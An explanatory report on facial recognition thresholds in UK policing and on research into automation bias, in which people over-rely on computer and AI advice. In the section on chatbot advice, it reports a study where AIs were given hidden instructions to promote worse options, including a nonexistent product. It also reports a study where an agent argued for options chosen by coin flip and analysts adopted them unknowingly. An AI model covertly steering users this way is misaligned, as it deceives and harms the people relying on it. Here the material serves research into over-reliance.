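When police search for someone who is not in the database, every reference image is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. As long as false hits are rare, doubling the number of images roughly doubles the false positive rate. The true positive rate hardly changes, because the right person's photograph gets the same score however many other images are in the database.

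Mansfield used this rule to adjust his results for NEC's live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. At a threshold of 0.60 and with 178,000 images on the list, he measured false alerts for 0.30 per cent of passes by volunteers who were not on it. He scaled that rate down to estimate rates of 0.017 per cent (about 1 in 6,000) with 10,000 images and 0.002 per cent with 1,000 images.

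Live facial recognition in London produces few false alerts, partly because the watchlist is short and the threshold is fairly strict. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, with a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. Nearly everyone who walks past the cameras is absent from the watchlist, so even a rate of 0.30 per cent would have produced about 10,000 false alerts from the same crowds.

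The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly 105 times as many as the laboratory used to test Cognitec's software. The laboratory's false positive rates are therefore likely to be too low for police searches at the same threshold, unless the different mix of people in the real database makes up for its size. The scaling rule can't be used to estimate the difference, because it works only while false hits are rare. Multiplying the 2.7 per cent rate at a threshold of 0.80 by 105 gives an impossible rate of more than 280 per cent. Measuring the real rate would require running the test on the full database.

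### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

The government knew about the differences between groups more than a year before it published them. According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the final report came in April 2025. The Home Office published it in December 2025. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before.

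Police chiefs had meanwhile changed the threshold twice. Wilding and Boffey describe the changes in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would cut the number that return a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500.

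In the documents, the police case against the higher threshold was that it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces said that a tactic that once worked now gave them little. This view is reasonable if the software only draws up a list for people to check. A stranger on the list takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missing name could leave a violent offender unidentified. The Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigator must look at every possible match, and that they must find other support for it before acting. According to the council's documents, as of November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the database.

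Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches waste police time and harm the people wrongly identified. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties organisation, called it "deeply troubling" that police kept using a system they knew to be biased. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, who are elected to oversee the police, described the bias as built in and concerning.

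The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak support for the police, because officers can question innocent people without arresting them, and nobody knows how often this has happened. Facial recognition also played a part in the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury in January 2026, soon after the council's documents became public. But the critics have not shown that the higher threshold was right. If it made police miss many serious offenders, the victims of those offenders would also have a complaint, and some of them would belong to the groups that the change protected.

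The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't settle the argument, because both figures count correct and false hits together. In 100 searches where 14 of the people are in the database, police might get 14 correct hits and 42 false ones at the low threshold, and the same 14 correct hits and no false ones at the high threshold. All 42 of the lost leads would be false. If 50 of the 100 people were in the database, the same percentages could come from 50 correct hits and 6 false ones at the low threshold, and 14 correct hits and no false ones at the high threshold. In that case, 36 of the 42 lost leads would have pointed to the right person.

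The laboratory's results make the first case seem more realistic. In the second, a search at the higher threshold finds only 28 per cent of the people who are there, whereas Cognitec's software still found 92 per cent of the volunteers at the strictest setting in the table. But the volunteers' photographs were good, and raising the threshold could lose many more correct matches with poor ones. Police could check this by rerunning past searches in which they later identified the suspect, using both thresholds, and counting the correct matches that disappeared at the higher one.

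Wilding and Boffey write that neither the Home Office nor the council would say which threshold police now use. The Home Office's figure of "over 99 per cent" suggests a threshold below about 0.80, because only there does the true positive rate in the laboratory's table pass 99 per cent. At those thresholds, between 3 and 33 per cent of searches for people who are not in the database return someone else.

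### The planned replacement

The police database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software although version 5.9 is available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The article quotes Cognitec as saying that its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has chosen to replace the software with an algorithm from another company, Idemia.

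The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. The highest score for a false pair was 3,051 and the lowest for a true pair was 3,981, so the two ranges did not overlap. With any threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not. Because it made no errors, error rates did not differ between groups.

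The result is much better than Cognitec's, but it still depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 2,010, 5 per cent of searches for absent people returned a stranger. The rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, a difference that was not statistically significant, though the one between older and younger people was. The gap between the humps may also disappear in use, because a hundred times as many reference images would give strangers more chances to score above 3,051, and blurred probe images could lower the scores of true pairs below 3,981.

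In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter of 19 March to the Home Secretary, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias. A few days later, answering a different question in Parliament, Jones said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, and has to weigh fairness against the need to find true matches. Jones also said that the government had committed £26 million to the new national system and that police would test it "in the coming months".

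Forces have even more freedom with live facial recognition, where each sets its own threshold. South Wales Police use 0.64 and will go lower only if an officer gives full reasons, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, but no law requires this.

Jones also said that police inspectors would look for wrongful arrests resulting from retrospective searches, and their report came out in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account, says that the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors also found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the laboratory's volunteers never had to deal with.

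### From a false hit to a wrongful action

A false hit harms the person it points to only if somebody acts on it. For any one search:

chance of a wrongful action = chance of a false hit × chance that the reviewer accepts it

In the example of 1,000 searches, a threshold of 0.70 produces about 293 false hits. If reviewers accept one false hit in a hundred, police will take action against about 3 innocent people, and if they accept one in ten, against about 29. A threshold of 0.85 produces fewer than 2 false hits, so accepting all of them would do less harm than accepting one in a hundred at 0.70. For the lower threshold to be as safe, reviewers would have to be about 160 times less likely to accept each false hit than at the higher one.

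Reviewers might be somewhat less likely to accept a false hit when the threshold is lower, because a stranger who scores 0.71 probably looks less like the suspect than one who scores 0.86 and is easier to rule out. But they also have many more faces to get through, which may make them more sceptical or more careless. A reviewer's error rate at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to her error rate at another.

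The National Physical Laboratory deliberately left reviewers out of its studies, so its figures measure only the chance of a false hit. The police argument for the lower threshold depends on how many false hits a trained officer would catch.

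## Flight-simulator and monitoring experiments

Psychologists can test whether people catch a computer's mistakes by giving volunteers an aid that sometimes fails and counting the failures they miss. The early experiments used simulated flying, which suits this test because a pilot usually has other instruments to check the computer against.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated plane on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the plane for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the experimenters counted how many of those each person noticed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between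 the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with other tasks competing for their attention noticed far fewer failures if the routine's reliability was constant than if it changed. People who only had to monitor the routine noticed failures very efficiently in either case.

Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Some of the steady routines performed poorly throughout, so high reliability can't fully explain the complacency. Perhaps people decide early how closely to watch a routine and reconsider only when its behaviour changes.

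### Professional pilots and the false engine fire

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine, and Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of them did so. Among pilots who used a traditional checklist and got no bad advice from a computer, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

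In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The automation failed in several ways during the simulated flights, and at one point it falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of an engine fire.

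This part of the experiment had no comparison group, but it hardly needed one, because a pilot with normal instruments and no fire message has no reason to shut down an engine. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember signs of fire that the simulator had never shown them, so a pilot's sincere statement that he checked the other instruments is weak evidence that he did.

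Experience did not protect them. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this study were more likely to make omission errors.

### Students with accurate gauges in view

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Skitka's report to NASA describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever their plane passed a point on a map or one of four gauges went into a red zone. There were 100 of these events. A gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds unless the student responded.

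Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Skitka writes in the discussion section that the aided students caught 65 per cent of the six unannounced events, but their average of 2.44 misses means they caught 59 per cent. The unaided students caught 97 per cent.

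The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 46 per cent followed five or six. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that 39 out of 40 students "almost always" followed the wrong instructions, but this overstates the result, because many students resisted them about as often as they complied.

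The aid was still useful overall. Skitka gives the average number of correct responses for all 100 events and for the 88 that the aid handled properly, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users with the aid handled about 11 more events correctly where it worked, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it failed. A manager who looked only at the totals would see an improvement of about 5 events and might not notice that users had become much worse at those 12.

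Van den Hoven's excuse applies to users who have nothing to check the computer against, but these students had accurate, independent gauges on the same screen and knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid. Missing information therefore can't explain their errors. Neither can poor eyesight or a confusing display, because the students without the aid read the same gauges almost perfectly.

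### Making people answer for their performance

If people rely on an aid to save effort, they might check it more when they have to account for what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance in the simulator afterwards. These students made fewer omission and commission errors if they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they had to justify their response times or how well they tracked the target. Cummings adds that accountability improved performance on the task as a whole.

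People seem to put their effort into whatever they will have to explain, so a clerk whose office holds her accountable for the number of claims she closes each day probably won't open more files.

In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, and it made no significant difference. Yet pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may reduce errors when it comes from the pilot rather than the experimenter, but it is equally possible that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

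In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on how accountability fits into work with technology, so the difference between students and pilots remains hard to explain.

### Adding a second person

Another experiment in Skitka's report compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a shorter version of the task. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through a set of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

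On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If each member of a pair independently missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The pairs got nothing like that benefit, which is a problem for any law that relies on two people to confirm a computer's match.

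Doing multiplication may have kept the co-pilots too busy to help. A co-pilot with no other task might have caught more, although few workplaces would pay someone only to watch. The sample was also large enough to reveal a big benefit but may have been too small to reveal a modest one.

Skitka tested other remedies in the same experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. Telling students they must check each instruction didn't significantly reduce commission errors either. But students who also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. They missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

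### Four explanations

Mosier and Skitka think people use the aid as a mental shortcut. Looking at gauges takes effort, and a message (or the lack of one) lets people skip it. If this is right, commission errors should mostly disappear when people have the contrary evidence directly in front of them, because there is no effort left to save.

Skitka tested this prediction with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time the experimenters stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source. Scenarios about a car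 and a nuclear reactor, with different students, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

These results suggest that students in the simulator followed bad instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, weak bias was more common than strong bias. However, real users rarely have exact reliability figures beside each piece of advice, and a student reading a scenario has no other task. There were also differences between people that the averages don't show. In the aeroplane scenario, one group of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

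In the car and reactor scenarios, one source recommended an action, such as shutting down the reactor, while the other recommended doing nothing. Students often preferred to act, whichever source recommended it. In the simulator, the aid usually prompted people to press a button when the gauges indicated that they should do nothing. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than for computers. This preference can't explain the omission errors, where people failed to act, or the 1992 result, where the pilots had to choose between two engines.

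A second explanation is excess trust. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described both complacency and automation bias as responses to "overtrust" in a system. If this explanation is right, people who think more highly of the aid will make more errors, and some will follow it even after seeing contrary evidence.

The 1999 experiment gives this mixed support. Users relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. But those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text reverses this relationship, as if those who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 2000 experiment found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers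 make better decisions. In earlier work, where the contrary information was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted who would follow the computer. Trust may therefore matter most once a person has seen the contrary information and has to decide which source to believe.

Parasuraman and Manzey also treated attention as central. People have limited attention, which they shift from the automated task to the manual ones. This predicts more errors when people have several tasks, as the 1993 experiment found. It also allows for people looking straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows, which neither a mental shortcut nor excess trust explains well. Later simulator experiments suggest that people can make commission errors this way, and also by checking incompletely or by discounting evidence they have understood.

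But automation bias doesn't require divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace. Attention may still have a role in these cases, since a single task can be demanding.

The last explanation is social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone. In one experiment that Skitka describes, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. Cummings suggests that users may treat a computer as another member of the group and leave part of the job and the responsibility to it. This would help explain why a second person didn't improve the crews' results.

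Answers to the 1999 questionnaires also fit this explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had another cause.

The accountability results don't settle which explanation is right, because people who must justify themselves have reason to try harder, pay attention and stop leaving work to a partner. The evidence best fits the view that omission errors come mostly from reduced attention, while commission errors have several causes. Skitka found this encouraging, because it should be easier to get people to look at a gauge than to change how they weigh its reading.

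### Whether relying on the aid is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who divides her attention as well as possible will still miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. To prove complacency, experimenters must show that she checked less often than she should have.

How often she should check depends on the costs. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when:

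cost of a check < chance that the aid is wrong × cost of an uncaught error

Suppose that reading a file takes £4 of the clerk's time and wrongly stopping a claimant's payments does £500 of harm. If one flag in 20 is wrong, leaving a flag unchecked costs £25 on average, so she should read every file. If only one in 200 is wrong, reading the files for 1,000 flags would cost £4,000 and prevent five errors that do £2,500 of harm. Reading none of them is cheaper, but anyone who later examined one of the five errors would find that the clerk had not opened the file.

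This is a good objection to treating every accepted error as a bias. It is less convincing against the 1999 experiment, where not checking had little apparent benefit. The aided students handled about six fewer events correctly than the unaided students, who watched all the gauges. Yet the aided students did not track the target significantly better, and they reported just as much effort and difficulty.

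A better defence of the pilots is that ignoring a real fire could be much worse than losing one engine. That might justify shutting down an engine when the signs conflict, but not doing so before checking the other signs, if checking takes only a few seconds.

The calculation also adds up costs that fall on different people. The office pays the £4 and the claimant suffers the £500 of harm. Even when one flag in 20 is wrong, a clerk who must hurry may find it rational to leave the files closed, since the expected £25 of harm per flag does not fall on her. The claimant still has good grounds to complain about her or the office that rushed her.

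### Limits and later replications

Most of the participants were students who took part for course credit after brief training. They were in no danger of a real crash, so they had less reason to check the automation than a pilot with passengers. The participants in the 1998 experiment were professionals, but they also knew that they were in a simulator.

The experimenters planted the failures and made them common. In the 1999 experiment, the aid was wrong about 12 events in 100, and the students knew that it could fail. A good cockpit system fails far less often, which gives its users even less reason to watch it. The experiment may therefore understate how often people miss rare failures, and it may also overstate how often trained people miss common ones. The 59 per cent figure is not an estimate of the share of failures that pilots or police officers would catch. The aids also only announced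 an event or named an action, whereas current AI can give reasons for its advice.

The samples were small, although the difference between aided and unaided students was too large to attribute to chance. The results for crews and training were less certain, and in 2001 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested both again with professional aircrews. Crews again did no better than pilots flying alone, and crew members falsely remembered signs of a fire. Training about automation bias, which had helped the students, made no difference to the professionals.

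Parasuraman and Manzey's review covers the wider research up to 2010. It supports the 1993 finding that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. It also finds that this happens to both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias either, so the students' improvement after training looks like the exception.

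## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

The aids in the flight simulators signalled an event or indicated which button to press. Researchers have since tested doctors, army cadets and data analysts with AI that estimates a quantity, identifies an object or presents arguments for a course of action. In the most informative experiments, participants make a decision both before and after receiving the advice, so researchers can see who changed their minds and whether they were right to.

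This design also shows why agreement with an AI is a poor measure of bias. Suppose that a doctor looks for tumours in 100 scans, and that her first answer matches the AI's in 90 of them. Only the other ten can reveal anything about her reliance, and they might turn out like this:

| | She keeps her answer | She changes it |
|---|---|---|
| She was right and the AI was wrong | 3 | 1 (over-reliance) |
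| She was wrong and the AI was right | 4 (under-reliance) | 2 |

Her main problem is under-reliance, since she rejected correct advice in four cases out of six and followed wrong advice in only one out of four. Her final answers match the AI's in 93 of the 100 scans, but that agreement alone doesn't show blind obedience.

The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice is a fair baseline only if the AI has not already influenced it. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing the AI's advice on each patient. The researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could affect even the answers people gave before seeing its advice. One way to avoid this is to collect all the unaided answers first.

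### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If too few are, the test may miss a genetic change that matters for treatment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this percentage for 20 images. Two weeks later, the same experts estimated it for the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working program, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on the rest.

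The experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage when they had the AI:

| | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38, about 7 per cent of all aided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

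These results are compatible because they measure different things. If an expert lowers her estimate from 70 to 60 per cent and the true figure is 55, her average error falls, but the laboratory would run the test either way. Advice can change the decision only when the estimate is near the threshold for running the test, and in those cases the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

The 7 per cent figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. It is not the chance that an expert will follow wrong advice. If, say, the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong in 100 cases, 38 changes would mean that experts followed the wrong advice in 38 per cent of those cases.

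However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24 per cent one day could easily estimate 27 per cent two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they can't say how often this happened.

They also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

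An expert who starts at 40 per cent, sees a prediction of 20 and settles on 30 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People typically give another person's advice a weight of about 0.3. On a modified version of the measure, the pathologists averaged 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen.

A weight of 0.5 can be sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and makes different errors. The modified measure also ignores direction, so an expert who moves away from the AI's number still gets a score above zero. A statistical model that accounts for direction gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate 0.55. But two competent estimates of the same image tend to be similar even if neither influenced the other, so without a comparison group the model may count some of that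 similarity as influence.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a plane. In most rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

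Kahn and colleagues report these results for the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, and that both groups reject right advice far more often than they follow wrong advice.

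The counts of rejected advice look unreliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total, and about 524 of those would have come with AI advice of any kind. The table counts almost as many, 516, so it probably includes rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516, and the table lists 229 rejections of right advice. Cadets identified 77 per cent of planes correctly in practice, so most of these "rejections" were probably cases where the cadet was already right and had no reason to change.

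The figures can be roughly corrected by assuming that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice. Cadets would then have disagreed with right advice about 59 times and rejected it about half of those times. Members of the public, who got only 52 per cent right in practice, would have rejected it about 80 per cent of the time. Cadets who were right at first would have switched to wrong advice about 10 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent. Both groups would still have under-relied more than they over-relied, but cadets would have done both less often than the public. Time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice, which would raise all of these figures somewhat.

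Under-reliance of this kind may come from confidence in one's first answer rather than distrust of computers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Their other results suggest that it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 11.1 per cent with a human one. For cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Much of the apparent response to computers in this experiment may be how people ordinarily treat advice.

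Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' advantage. After a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, the cadets still followed wrong advice only 8 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the public. However, the experiment cannot show that the teaching caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose and get into a military academy may differ from other students in ways the adjustment does not cover.

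### When correcting the computer takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,784 American adults. Each participant checked ten numbers that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three numbers were all correct or all wrong, whether anyone who reported an error also had to supply the correct number, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

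People who had to supply the correct number accepted more wrong numbers. This matters for offices like the clerk's, where approving a flag takes one click and overruling it requires a written justification. The employer may intend the extra step to encourage care, but it also gives the clerk a reason not to find a mistake.

The bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. This is some evidence against a common explanation of why many experiments find automation bias, which is that participants have no incentive to check the advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this may account for much of the bias. It counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find it used experts doing something close to their real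 jobs. The explanation could still be partly right, because a small bonus is a weak substitute for a professional's reputation or a patient's health.

A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong numbers. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes at least a week before the task, in a survey that seemed unrelated, so participants' answers could not have been explanations of what they had just done, as those of Skitka's students may have been. However, the study did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also have been more careful people. Scepticism would be less useful with an AI that was nearly always right.

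### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the answer harder to reject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no errors. The study had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether advice with errors was worse than no advice.

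*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment in which people solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some of them could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The term is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because someone who finds a puzzle hard and asks for help has some reason to accept the answer, and these puzzles are hard because the right answer feels wrong.

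People may be no better at noticing advice that works against their interests. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. They then consulted an AI and rated the options again. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which in one type of case was a nonexistent product. Preference for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 per cent of people with a misleading adviser still called it helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent of those with a neutral one.

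### When either option is defensible

The tasks in all of these experiments had right and wrong answers, or at least better and worse ones. But much professional work involves choices on which competent people disagree. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested what happens to such choices when people work with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. They worked with Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested.

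They asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, with the agent writing the code. The analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out whether one thing caused another. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make:

- whether to measure a farm's output per hectare or per unit of operating cost
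- whether to compare farms' levels of output, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more
- whether to recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for its option, not to falsify data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

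KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Because a coin toss had decided which option the agent argued for, the agent must have caused the difference. When the agent argued against analysts who had already taken a side, 60 per cent of them switched.

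The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant. The earlier choices, however, largely determined the final recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the options the agent had favoured on the first four decisions alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 per cent figure.

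The experiment shows that the agent influenced analysts' choices, but not that they over-relied on it in the sense of accepting wrong output, because both options were defensible. Many analysts probably had no preference of their own. The agent stated its position before the analyst did in 77 per cent of decisions, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It is reasonable to accept a colleague's suggestion when two methods are equally good. The experiment did not include a human colleague, so it doesn't show whether analysts would have resisted a person's suggestions any more.

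When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half said that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. They were not necessarily dishonest or confused, since a person who accepts a good argument can fairly give it as her own reason. However, van den Hoven identified dependent users by their inability to explain what they did without referring to the system. These analysts could explain their choices fluently without mentioning the agent, although a coin flip had decided most of those choices. A manager would therefore have learned very little from the explanations about whether the analysts had exercised independent judgement.

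The instruction to take sides makes the experiment somewhat artificial, but even without instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many teams use the same agent, their analyses could agree for that reason alone, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

KIberblick reports other limits. The study used only one task, with invented data, and the analysts were new to farming. Nearly a third had worked professionally in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 participants had started. These limits are unlikely to account for an effect as large as 86 per cent, but the figure could be quite different for specialists working on a subject they know well.

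### Expertise, time pressure and confidence

Experts usually resist wrong advice better than novices, but not reliably. In an experiment on mammograms published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they said came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

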